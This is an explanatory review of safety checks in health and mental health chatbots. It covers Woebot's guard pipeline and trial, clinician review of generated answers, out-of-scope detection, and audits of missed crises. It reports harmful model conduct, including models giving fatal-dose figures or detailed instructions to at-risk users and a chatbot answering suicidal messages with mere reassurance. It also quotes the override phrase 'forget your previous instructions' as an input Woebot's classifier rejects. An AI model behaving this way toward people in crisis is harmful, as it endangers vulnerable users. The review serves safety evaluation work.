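For ordinary messages, regenerating a rejected draft barely reduces safety and spares 4% of users a stock reply. But when the model has misunderstood the message, each new attempt gives it another chance to produce a harmful draft that the check misses. A rejected draft is a sign that the model may have misunderstood, so in high-stakes advice one or two rejections are a good reason to stop generating.

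In a repair, the software tells the model which rule it broke and asks for a corrected version. The preprint *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) tested this with five models on clinical scenarios. Five sets of fixed rules checked each output for problems such as incorrect format, missing information or the model exceeding its authority. If an output still failed after repair, the software withheld it and referred the case to a clinician.

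With that referral available, at most 6% of the outputs that users would see broke a rule, for every model. But the share of outputs delivered varied widely between models. It was over 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and less than half for the small model Qwen 7B.

The researchers then removed the referral and scored the model's own output whenever repair failed. Qwen 7B broke the rules in 44% to 50% of cases even in its best configuration, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed close to zero. Qwen's output was often too badly formatted for the repair step to use, so fewer than 10% of its repairs succeeded. Wu and colleagues designed this condition as an engineering test. A real service without clinicians would normally send a prepared reply instead of the failed output.

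Prepared replies are predictable but can be inadequate. One emergency physician reviewed 20 cases in which the software had withheld the output. None of the replacement messages seemed harmful, but all lacked critical information because they did little more than advise the user to consult a healthcare provider. Such a message could dangerously delay care for someone having an asthma attack at night. The prepared reply should therefore include where to get urgent help, at least when the service cannot rule out an emergency.

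### One message through Woebot's checks

Woebot, a chatbot that teaches techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, was scripted for most of its history. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a version that added generated text. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 generative mental health chatbots in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* and considered Woebot's set of checks the most fully described.

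In an example from the trial, a user who has had a stressful day writes, "I'm depressed." The message and the reply go through these steps:

1. A classifier looks for concerning language. The people who labelled its training examples looked for "clear intent to harm themselves or others", or mention of a recent act of this kind. "I'm depressed" is neither, so the message continues. If the classifier had flagged it, the language model would never have received it, and Woebot would have offered a list of helplines.
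2. Another classifier decides whether the message is on topic. It lets through requests for help and typing errors such as "maybr", and turns back gibberish, unrelated questions and commands such as "forget your previous instructions". Woebot steers the user who sent one of these back to the conversation.
3. The software puts the message in a prompt with rules for the model. The model must not diagnose, give medical advice, use offensive language or answer off-topic questions. If it can't answer, it should apologise and repeat its request.
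4. Microsoft, which hosted the model, runs its own filter on both the prompt and the reply, looking for hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm content.
5. Code checks that the reply has the required format and contains no word from a banned list.

The user then reads a reply saying that the day's stress seems to have left them feeling down and asking if that's right. They answer "pretty much".

Only the last step is an exact check. Three of the others depend on classifiers, and the prompt can't guarantee that the model will follow it. None of the published output checks is designed to detect medical advice or a diagnosis, though the banned words may catch some cases. Woebot relied mainly on the model following its prompt to enforce the rules against giving either, which matter most in a health service.

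### What the Woebot trial found

In October 2023, the researchers recruited 160 adults in the United States and randomly gave 81 the generative version and 79 a rule-based version with the same features. Both versions restated users' problems, helped them challenge negative thoughts and invited them to write about things they were grateful for. Both also used the classifier for concerning language. The trial lasted two weeks, and neither the participants nor the statistician knew who had which version.

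| Measure | Generative | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Problems restated accurately | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Satisfaction, from 8 to 32 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the chatbot at the end, from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Exchanges per person | 267 | 342 |
| People whose messages triggered the concerning-language classifier | 17 | 13 |

The generative version's clearest benefit was in restating users' problems. Woebot asked users whether it had understood them, and two members of the study team counted the answers. The rule-based version was wrong about three times in ten and the generative one about once in fifty. Each person contributed several statements, which makes the percentages less certain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A user who answered "pretty much" confirmed that the restatement was accurate, but that answer doesn't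 show whether it was helpful or safe.

This better understanding did not make people more satisfied. The trial was too small to detect modest differences, and Campellone and colleagues report the results only descriptively. They suggest that the generative version may be more efficient because people needed fewer exchanges, but people may just have had less to say to it.

After the trial, two members of the study team read each of the 2,207 generated replies, and the lead investigator settled disagreements. A reply passed if it gave no advice or diagnosis, contained no offensive language and did not answer an off-topic question. All of them passed. Before the trial, testers had also posed as 42 invented users and found no violations. No participant had a serious adverse event or any adverse event attributed to the software.

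The reviewers found four replies they considered undesirable. Three were in Spanish, sent in one session to a user who had written in Spanish (for example, "bien"). The researchers count these three as passes in their results but call them a "guardrail break" when discussing the trial's limitations. The Spanish replies posed no danger here, but a banned-word list in English is little use for checking Spanish.

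The other reply went to someone who had written only that they felt "hungover". Woebot answered that this often comes from drinking too much, which "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reply is on topic and polite, and it contains no diagnosis or advice, so it breaks none of the four rules, but it could harm someone trying to stop drinking. Banning the word "drinking" would have blocked this reply, but also sensible replies about alcohol.

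### How much the 100% figure proves

The 3/n rule works because the chance of seeing no failures in n independent replies, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5% when the failure rate p is about 3/n. For 2,207 replies with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.14%, or 1 in 740. At that rate, a service that sent a million such replies would send about 1,400 that break a rule.

However, replies to the same person are not independent. A user who writes in Spanish or keeps asking about medication may get several bad replies while everyone else gets none. The three Spanish replies in one session are an example. Counting users instead of replies avoids assuming that replies are independent. None of the 81 users received a reply that broke a rule, so the share who would receive at least one in two weeks could be as high as 3/81, or about 3.7%. Among 10,000 similar users, that would be up to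 370.

Both calculations assume that the reviewers recognised every failure. If they recognised only a fraction s of failures, the upper limit becomes 3/(sn), so it would double to about 0.27% of replies if they noticed half. The reviewers belonged to the study team, which does not report how often reviewers agreed with each other. Woebot Health paid for the trial, and all 15 authors worked there at the time.

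The limits also apply only to people like those in the trial. The researchers excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year. Even so, about a fifth of the generative group sent at least one message that triggered the concerning-language classifier. The researchers don't say how many worrying messages it missed. If it missed one from a person in danger, the model's reply could pass the review without directing them to help, because none of the four rules required that.

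There were also only about 27 generated replies per person, compared with an average of 267 exchanges, so most of what people read probably came from the script. A chatbot that generated every reply would have far more opportunities to break a rule in two weeks.

The figure also does not show which checks were useful. The researchers do not report how many drafts the output checks stopped, so the model may have behaved well without them. They suggest testing the system with individual checks removed. Such a test would need a different model, because OpenAI has retired text-davinci-003, which produced most of the generated text. Woebot Health has also closed its app. A newer model might follow the prompt better, but the trial's 2,207 replies do not measure its failure rate.

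### Evidence since the Woebot trial

Wu and colleagues show that a good score on a set of rules does not guarantee safe advice. In their largest test, they tested Llama 70B on 2,935 scenarios based on patients' records from three hospital sites. When cases could be referred to a clinician, 0.0% of the delivered outputs broke a rule. A physician then read 30 outputs that had passed and judged 5 potentially harmful, including 2 at the most serious level. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug.

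Because one reviewer checked only 30 outputs, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 34%. Even 7% is far above the 0.0% from the automatic score. The rules were not designed to detect errors in clinical reasoning, so a stricter threshold or another round of repair would not have caught them.

Few trials allow a comparison with Woebot. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) note in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* that few studies have directly compared the two types. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or a group that only completed assessments. Their trial was designed to measure depression, anxiety and well-being, and had no scripted chatbot for comparison.

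In a pilot study, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, an automatic check flagged 8% of participants. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and none of the people flagged needed to be contacted under the study's criteria. The workload was manageable, but reviewing alerts reveals only false alarms, so someone also has to read conversations that triggered no alert to find missed emergencies.

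Most developers have not looked for such failures systematically. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 chatbots, and only the studies of Woebot and Therabot, another therapy chatbot, reported formal monitoring for adverse events. Five studies excluded people because of suicidal thoughts. HopeBot, which relied on its prompt for safety, answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care.

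Therabot had a crisis detector and a model trained on transcripts that experts had selected, and clinicians supervised its replies. The clinicians had to step in 13 times to correct replies, including some that gave inappropriate medical advice.

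## Clinician approval of generated answers

Automatic checks let through some replies that a doctor would reject, so some services have clinicians read what the model writes. With approval before sending, the user receives nothing until a clinician has read and released the answer. With correction after sending, the user gets the answer at once, and a clinician reads it later and sends a correction if necessary. With approval for the answer set, the person who asked never sees the model's draft. A clinician reviews it later, and the service adds the approved version to its fixed answer set for the next person who asks the same question.

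| Arrangement | When the user gets an answer | What the clinician has to read | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sending | After the review | Every answer | The clinician misses an error, or the user comes to harm while waiting |
| Correction after sending | Within seconds | Every answer | The user acts on a bad answer before the correction arrives |
| Approval for the answer set | Within seconds if the set has an answer, otherwise a fallback reply | One draft for each new question | The selector picks the wrong approved answer |

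Let b be the probability that a generated answer is harmful, μ the probability that the clinician misses the harm, and a the probability that the user acts before a correction arrives. The probability that a harmful answer does its damage is

approval before sending: bμ

correction after sending: b × [μ + (1 − μ) × a]

With invented values of 5% for b, 20% for μ and 50% for a, the results are 1% and 3%. Someone in the middle of an asthma attack will act on the answer immediately, so a is close to 1 and the second result rises to nearly 5%, about the same as with no review. The first result stays at 1%, but it leaves out the harm of waiting, which could be far greater for this user.

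Approving the answer set takes the least clinician time of the three methods. If a service's users send 10,000 messages a month but ask only 300 different questions, a clinician reads 300 drafts once instead of 10,000 answers every month. However, the first person to ask each question doesn't get an answer.

### The asthma chatbot that kept its drafts back

Brisa is a scripted chatbot for adults with asthma in Britain. It estimates the risk of an attack in the next three months, tracks symptoms and gives advice about triggers such as pets and cold weather. *A text-based conversational agent for asthma support* (Cook, Peters and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with 150 people in three waves, beginning in April, July and October 2023. Two respiratory specialists read every path through the script before launch.

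People in the first wave were frustrated when Brisa failed to recognise a response, and they asked for a chatbot that could handle unexpected questions. In August 2023, the team tried using ChatGPT to answer questions the script did not cover. They kept the experiment inside a separate question feature so it could not interfere with the scripted conversations.

To keep the answers reliable, the researchers told ChatGPT to draw on two trusted websites, run by the National Health Service and the charity Asthma + Lung UK, but an instruction in the prompt could not stop the model from inventing things. The test answers read naturally and contained useful information, but some left out points that a clinician would consider important. For example, an answer about an asthma attack might give the main steps but omit a caveat about certain medicines, and this omission could lead to harm even if every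 sentence in the answer were true.

Cook and colleagues also object to paraphrasing itself. Experts have refined the standard advice for an asthma attack to be clear, short and safe, and emergency guidance and action plans repeat it consistently. A language model rewords what it has learned, so even a good answer replaces tested wording with untested wording.

The team therefore decided to send users generated answers only after an expert had reviewed them. If a question matched one in the database, Brisa sent the approved answer. If not, it referred the user to a reputable website and an asthma helpline, and GPT-3.5 added a draft answer to a queue. A specialist could edit the draft and add it to the approved answers.

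Only 12 people used the feature, and they asked 24 questions. This is too few to show how quickly the answer set would grow or how often Brisa would match a question to the wrong answer. Some questions were serious, such as "How do I deal with an asthma attack?" and "Can I increase my Fostair dose?" (Fostair is an asthma inhaler).

Users still found the conversation limited. The share who said they would recommend Brisa fell from 8 of 17 in the second wave to 14 of 52 in the third. Cook and colleagues suspect that people had grown used to ChatGPT by then and expected more, but part of the fall may be chance, because only 17 people answered in the second wave.

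### CataractBot

A hospital can answer every question immediately by sending the generated text first and checking it afterwards. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, describe an eye hospital in Bangalore that did this for 24 weeks. 318 cataract patients and their caregivers sent 1,992 messages over WhatsApp. Five doctors checked the medical answers, and two patient coordinators checked answers about matters such as scheduling and insurance.

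CataractBot writes its answers from a knowledge base compiled by the hospital. It replies in about nine seconds and marks the answer as unverified. The patient's doctor then receives the question and answer and must say whether the answer is "accurate and complete". If the doctor chooses "Yes", the patient gets a message saying that the doctor has approved the answer. If the doctor chooses "No", the patient gets a warning to wait for a correction. The doctor then types the correction, and the language model merges it with the original answer.

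The doctor does not see the merged answer before it goes out, which saves time but again leaves the final text unreviewed. Sachdeva and colleagues inspected 60 merged answers and found that the model had included the correction properly in all of them. By the 3/n rule, it could still fail in up to 5% of cases.

The experts corrected 18.06% of the generated answers, 187 medical and 114 logistical. Most corrections seem to have filled gaps. Of the answers they marked "No", 45% were only "I don't know". Sachdeva and colleagues report in their introduction that 76% of corrections added new information, but their detailed findings give 66% for medical answers and 30% for logistical ones, which cannot average to 76%. Corrections of fact were much rarer on either count, at about 8% and 2%. In one, the bot had told a patient to eat their usual diet after surgery, but the doctor advised against oily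 food because it can cause coughing, which strains the eyes.

Corrections were also used to expand the knowledge base. A senior surgeon reviewed answers the experts had verified, accepted 71% of them, and edited about half of those before adding them. The share of the bot's answers that experts marked accurate and complete rose from 65.6% in the first four weeks to 84.6% in the last four. The growing knowledge base is a likely reason, but more lenient marking could also explain the rise, and no independent reviewer marked the answers.

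The knowledge base also came to include conflicting advice from doctors. The bot told a patient to wait 10 days after surgery before washing their hair, and one doctor verified the answer. Another doctor corrected the same advice to two weeks, and the surgeon added that to the knowledge base too. The bot then gave "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days", and doctors kept correcting it according to their own preferences. A "verified" answer therefore had one doctor's approval, and a colleague might have rejected it. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest giving each doctor a separate section of the knowledge base.

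### Supervision in the Therabot trial

The Therabot trial also relied on correcting replies after they were sent, but its participants had clinical symptoms. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers assigned 106 to the chatbot and the rest to a waiting list. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, trained staff reviewed all of Therabot's replies after they were sent and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate.

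Hepburn describes how Therabot handled crises in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*. When a separate classifier detected signs of a crisis, a flashing button offered a direct connection to emergency and crisis lines, and a member of the care team called or texted the user. Therabot kept generating replies in the meantime, so users in crisis read sentences that nobody had approved. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, told Hepburn that shutting down the conversation could have serious consequences for someone who is willing to talk to the chatbot but won't pick up the phone.

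About 100 people used Therabot, sending an average of 260 messages each. Staff corrected its replies 13 times and stepped in another 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. If it replied once to each message, staff corrected about one in 2,000 of the roughly 26,000 replies they supervised. This low rate counts only the errors they noticed.

Depression scores fell by 6.1 points after four weeks in the Therabot group and by 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. A team supported the chatbot during the trial, so these results cannot show what would happen without one. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports the researchers' caution that, without clinicians' oversight, generative chatbots can become dangerous to people in a crisis.

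The workload is hard to reconcile with the shortage of providers that such a chatbot is meant to address. Jacobson says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. If those 1,600 people used Therabot as much as the trial's participants did, they would send 416,000 messages. At ten seconds per reply, the provider would need almost 1,160 hours to read the answers. Even spread over eight weeks, that is more than three times a full-time job.

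### Google's g-AMIE

Researchers at Google tried to reduce how much physicians have to read by having them approve one message per consultation. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of AMIE, an experimental system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. g-AMIE asks about symptoms and medical history but must not give individual medical advice, which the researchers define as a diagnosis or a recommendation for care tailored to the patient.

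A second model checks each reply for such advice and revises it up to three times. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a case note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

In the test, actors played patients in 60 invented cases. Each case also went to an early-career physician and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who had to follow the same rules. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the notes without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians then rated the results.

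g-AMIE kept to the ban on individual advice in 90.0% of cases, compared with 91.7% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 71.7% for the early-career physicians. The boundary is blurry, however. When three people had earlier labelled 1,309 turns of dialogue for medical advice, they agreed on only 80%, and in the main test a single rater judged each case.

The reviewing physicians accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Their review took about 40% less time than physicians had spent on complete text consultations in an earlier study. This is a substantial time saving if it holds in practice, but the two studies involved different cases and doctors.

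The physicians' edits improved the diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. In 26 cases, the raters judged that the physicians had not edited the message to the patient appropriately. Since the physicians withheld only four messages, at least 22 of those 26 would have gone to the patient.

Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. g-AMIE's diagnoses were already better than the human interviewers', which left less room for improvement. The reviewers had no training in the task and may have disagreed with the raters about what a good note should contain. Even so, the results count against the assumption that a doctor's approval automatically makes a system safer.

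*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE with real patients under much closer supervision. Patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care visit while a physician watched the whole conversation by screen sharing, ready to step in. The patient's own doctor received the transcript before the visit. Live supervision almost eliminates the delay but requires one physician for every conversation, so it suits a trial better than a routine service.

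### Reviewers who are tired, lenient or late

The usual objection to relying on reviewers is that they get tired, approve too readily and answer too late. The evidence for fatigue is indirect. Physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's cases said in interviews that reading and editing the notes took a lot of effort, and Vedadi and colleagues suspect the notes' length added to it. Therabot's staff faced the opposite risk, since someone who has read hundreds of good replies in a row may stop expecting a bad one.

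The evidence on whether clinicians approve drafts too leniently is mixed. Some hospitals already give clinicians AI drafts of replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* finds that in real pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts, edited nearly all of those they did use, and did not consistently save time. These clinicians were evidently not approving every draft. But the g-AMIE test shows that a physician can edit a message and still leave it inadequate, so the number of edits is a poor measure of safety. A service could measure leniency directly by adding drafts with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers approve.

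Lateness is the best documented of the three. CataractBot's experts took 160 minutes on average to verify an answer. The system also sent 52% of medical questions to a second doctor because the first had not responded within three hours. The experts never verified 25% of logistical answers, compared with 1% of medical ones, partly because patients asked the same questions repeatedly the day before surgery. In about an eighth of the unverified cases, an expert had marked the answer wrong but never supplied the correction that the patient had been told to expect.

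These delays are tolerable for a question about washing one's hair. A stricter deadline only partly solves the problem of delay. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan. Alan's general practitioners must rate every reply within 15 minutes, but Mo still excludes high-risk conversations.

Someone who types "blue inhaler isn't doing much, can't really sleep" cannot wait 15 minutes for a doctor to release an answer. g-AMIE's rules would also stop the system from telling this user to go to hospital, because it must leave individual recommendations to the physician. Brisa would refer the user to a helpline if it found no match, but the live asthma nurse it linked to was available only during opening hours. A service that uses any of the three arrangements therefore needs to check each message before it enters the review queue and, if it detects an emergency,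 immediately send a response that clinicians have approved in advance.

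## How guards fail on unanticipated inputs

An unanticipated input is a kind of message that a guard's designers did not plan or test for. Some people deliberately write such messages to get around a guard, but all the failures below can happen to people who simply write what is on their mind.

| Kind of failure | Message to an asthma service | What the user may get |
|---|---|---|
| A question outside the script | "can I take this with my blood pressure tablets?" | A guide to inhaler technique |
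| Danger expressed indirectly or in private code | "who'd feed the cat if I wasn't around" | A routine reply about pets as a trigger |
| An unplanned language or dialect | "I'm fair peched" (Scots for out of breath) | "Sorry, I didn't understand that" |
| Risk that builds over many turns | Two puffs of the blue inhaler on Monday, four on Tuesday, eight on Wednesday | "Thanks for logging your symptoms" each day |
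| A guard that fires wrongly and cuts off help | "I'm giving up smoking because of my asthma" | A suicide-helpline screen instead of advice on quitting |

### Questions outside the script

A question is out of scope if the designers did not intend the system to answer it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that explains the settings of a clinical research platform. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, answering could break regulations or professional rules even if the recommendation is correct. The assistant should refuse or redirect the user, but the software must first detect that the question is out of scope.

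A common method is to measure how poorly a message fits the examples the system was built on. Let s(m) be this score for message m, and let τ be the fallback threshold:

if s(m) > τ, send the fallback reply; otherwise, send the selector's choice

A low threshold sends many users the fallback reply, but a high one passes more strange messages to the selector, which will match them to a reply even if none fits.

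Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are out of scope. If its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it catches 90, misses 10 and wrongly flags 495 in-scope messages. About 85% of the fallback replies then go to people whose questions the service could have answered. If the errors are independent, a user who sends ten in-scope messages has a 40% chance of getting at least one fallback reply (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

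As with the emergency check, lowering the threshold would reduce the misses but interrupt more people. The extra interruptions are a serious drawback if the fallback reply gives people no way forward, but more acceptable if it asks a clarifying question that lets most of them continue.

Results on real messages are worse than in this example. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for a commercial assistant that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. A small classifier picks the most likely intent, and a second program scores how unusual the message is. If the score exceeds a threshold, a language model with 8 billion parameters reads descriptions of the three most likely intents and either picks one or labels the message out of scope.

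When the language model made the final decision on every message, it found 40.3% of the out-of-scope messages without extra training and 69.8% with it. In both cases, about 51% of the messages it flagged were actually out of scope. Without the extra training, overall performance fell as the researchers sent more messages to the language model, so replacing a small trained classifier with a larger general model can make detection worse.

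Zaera and colleagues did the extra training without examples of out-of-scope questions. They took ordinary messages, removed the correct intent from the list of options and taught the model to answer "out of scope". This is practical because nobody can collect examples of everything users might ask. But the model learned only from messages about subjects the assistant covers, and a parent's message about a swallowed coin may look nothing like them.

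They also compared their detector with an earlier one on messages to an online gaming company, about 68% of which were out of scope. The earlier detector found 95.0% of the out-of-scope messages but handled only 41.1% of the in-scope ones correctly. The new detector found 74.8% of the out-of-scope messages and handled 55.7% of the in-scope ones correctly. A health service using the earlier detector would rarely answer a question it shouldn't, but most people with ordinary questions would not get the right reply.

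Designers can also drop the threshold and rely on a "none of these" label, as in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025). This is simpler, but it leaves them without a threshold to adjust when the detector interrupts too many or too few people.

A language model that selects scripted answers must also recognize when a question is out of scope, and *MisleadQA* (2026) suggests that models are weak at judging scope. Researchers asked models whether passages applied to the case in a question. The models were right at least 96% of the time when the passage applied, but only 62% of the time when it did not, even though the passage stated what it covered. The test concerned reference texts rather than users' messages, but a selector with the same bias would treat out-of-scope questions as ones it could answer.

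Out-of-scope detection measures how unfamiliar a message is, which is a poor indicator of danger. "Blue inhaler isn't doing much, can't really sleep" is clearly within an asthma service's scope, so even a perfect detector would pass it to the selector, which could still choose the sleep tips.

### Danger that users do not state

People often disclose risk through vague remarks, which makes assessment hard for clinicians too (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*). In earlier work, a therapy chatbot called Amanda identified risk in only a minority of the cases where a human reader did. When one participant described severe anxiety, the chatbot asked nothing further about it.

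The largest recent test using such messages is *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026). The study sent each of 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets to five general-purpose models three times, without added instructions. Another model call then scored each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria written by a team that included psychologists and people with experience of mental illness.

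| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | 1.2% at most |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The overall rates of harmful replies look reassuring partly because about 60% of the messages showed no sign of a crisis. The rates were much higher for self-harm messages, and the differences between models were large. A health service could therefore multiply its rate of harmful replies just by switching models.

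The models usually handled plain statements of distress well but did worse when a user asked for information without saying why. When asked what dose of non-prescription medicine would be fatal, Llama 4 Scout gave amounts for several drugs before adding an emergency number. Grok 4 Fast often opened with a brief caution and then gave detailed instructions. An output check that looked only for a warning or a helpline would pass both kinds of reply.

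Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that models gave such answers even to messages they could label as signs of a crisis when asked to classify them. This is a good argument for a separate input check, because a model that answers a dangerous message might stop the same message if its only task were to look for danger.

The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4o mini scored all the replies, including its own. Its scores were within one point of a human expert's in 84% of cases, while two experts' scores were that close to each other in 95%. The models tested were also small or fast versions, and newer ones have since appeared.

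Experts also disagree about which messages are crises. Four of them labelled a sample, and when one chose "anxiety crisis", another chose "no crisis" about half the time. A service therefore has to decide what counts as a crisis before it can measure how many crises its check misses.

### Languages and dialects

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested only English messages and warn that their results may not apply to other languages. They also found that models often gave American helplines, even though the researchers were working outside the United States. A guard can therefore recognise a crisis and still give the user a number that does not work in their country.

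A language detector can direct a message in Spanish to Spanish-language replies or a Spanish-speaking nurse. It would have helped with the Spanish replies that Woebot's checks missed. It is less useful for dialect, because "I'm fair peched" looks like English with a typing error. A check might ignore the unfamiliar word and flag nothing in the rest.

To test whether a check misses emergencies in some languages or dialects, a service can ask speakers of each one to rewrite known emergency messages as they would type them at home. It can then measure recall separately for each group, because a check that missed every emergency from 2% of users could still have an overall recall of 98%. But this test would need the usual 300 or so emergency messages for every dialect, and most services will struggle to collect that many.

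### The Ash audit

Tests with prepared messages cannot show how often real users write something the designers did not expect. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a generative mental health chatbot. The report is a preprint, and four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

Ash has two layers of protection against suicide and self-harm. The first is the conversational model, which the company trained on psychotherapy data and experts' annotations to recognise risk and give out crisis resources such as 988, the American crisis line. The second is a separate classifier for users' messages. An embedding model flags messages that might indicate risk, and a slower language model checks them to remove false alarms. If the language model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with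 crisis resources.

The researchers took 10,000 conversations each from September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share them. A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If it flagged a conversation that the classifier had missed, two psychologists reviewed the conversation, and a third settled disagreements.

| | September | December | Total |
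|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge's flagging rule | At least 1 of 4 readings | At least 3 of 4 readings | |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Crisis resources given by the conversational model | 42 | 35 | 77 |
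| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier alone missed 80 confirmed cases. Even if all 456 conversations it caught involved real risk, it found at most 85% of the cases among those the judge flagged (456 of 536). The conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases.

The remaining three conversations involved self-harm but not suicide. In one, the user wrote the ambiguous abbreviation "SH" as the conversation was ending. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but didn't give a helpline until two conversations later. In the third, Ash talked a user through an urge to self-harm without giving any resources, although the user had received them a week earlier and received them again three days later. This user wrote afterwards that the urge had gone away. Stamatis and colleagues regard all three as edge cases rather than true misses,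 but a service cannot assume that the next such user will have the same outcome.

The paper reports a failure rate of 0.38%, which is 3 divided by the 800 flagged conversations, but clinicians found no risk in 264 of them. Excluding those 264 gives 3 in 536, or 0.56%, assuming every conversation the classifier caught was a real case. The methods section defines the main measure as a share of the cases clinicians confirmed, which would be 3 in 80, or 3.75%. That figure overstates the failure rate of the whole system because it covers only cases the classifier had already missed.

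The researchers call 0.38% a lower bound because clinicians did not read the 19,200 conversations that the judge left unflagged. If a user hinted at self-harm and the judge, the classifier and the conversational model all missed it, the audit recorded no failure. If one in 1,000 of those unread conversations contained such a case, there would be about 19 more failures, making 22 instead of 3. Clinicians could estimate the number of missed cases by reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations.

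The change in flagging rule may also make December's results look better than they were. In September, a conversation went to review if one of four readings was positive, but in December it took three. Clinicians confirmed risk in 16% of the conversations they read in September and 51% in December, which suggests that the stricter rule removed many false alarms. It probably also removed ambiguous real cases, the ones a guard is most likely to miss, so the zero in December is weak evidence that Ash had improved.

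### When a second layer helps

The probability that two layers both miss a case is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

A second layer is valuable if it works well on the cases the first layer misses, which may be much harder than average. In the Ash audit, the conversational model failed in 3 of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed (3.75%). With so few failures, the true rate could be between about 1% and 11%.

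This shows that the conversational model was a useful backup, but not that the two layers fail independently. To test for independence, the researchers would need to know how often the model failed to give resources in cases the classifier caught. If that rate was also near 4%, the layers' errors would look independent, but if it was 0.5%, the cases the classifier missed would be much harder for the model too.

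One user's private code shows how a classifier and a conversational model can complement each other. The user had told Ash that certain shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts and self-harm scars, and that colours showed the level of risk. Black meant "intensely thinking of it" and red meant "about to do it". Later, the user sent only the symbols and colours. The classifier did not flag these messages because they did not mention suicide or self-harm, but the conversational model recognised the code and gave crisis resources. A keyword list could not have included the code in advance, because its meaning came from the user's own explanation.

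When a user wrote the abbreviation "SH" at the end of a conversation, the classifier did not catch it, and the model did not give crisis resources before the user left. Another check that reads the same short message might not help, because the message contains so little information. Asking "What do you mean by SH?" could help, but only if the user is still there to answer.

Vowels and colleagues built a system with one GPT-4o chatbot to hold the conversation, another to monitor it for risk and a third to carry out a structured assessment. Separating the tasks gives each chatbot a clearer role, and the system completed full assessments in most simulated conversations. But like MIBot's moderator, the monitoring chatbot may miss the same problems as the chatbot it checks.

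A layer that collects new information avoids some of this overlap. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes Sona, a wellbeing chatbot that uses a fixed questionnaire to ask users directly about suicidal thoughts. Someone who would not bring up such thoughts in a chat may still report them when asked. A language model also reads the transcript after each conversation. During a 30-day period in the second phase of the study, the system raised 284 alerts about 172 people, and only 50 of those alerts came from conversations.

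An alert also has to lead to help. Clinicians began trying to contact people after an average of 11.5 minutes but reached only 73 of the 172. The app showed crisis phone numbers immediately when the questionnaire raised an alert, so people who missed the clinician's call could still phone for help. The transcript check runs only after the conversation has ended, which is late for anyone in immediate danger while writing.

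### Inconsistent crisis notices

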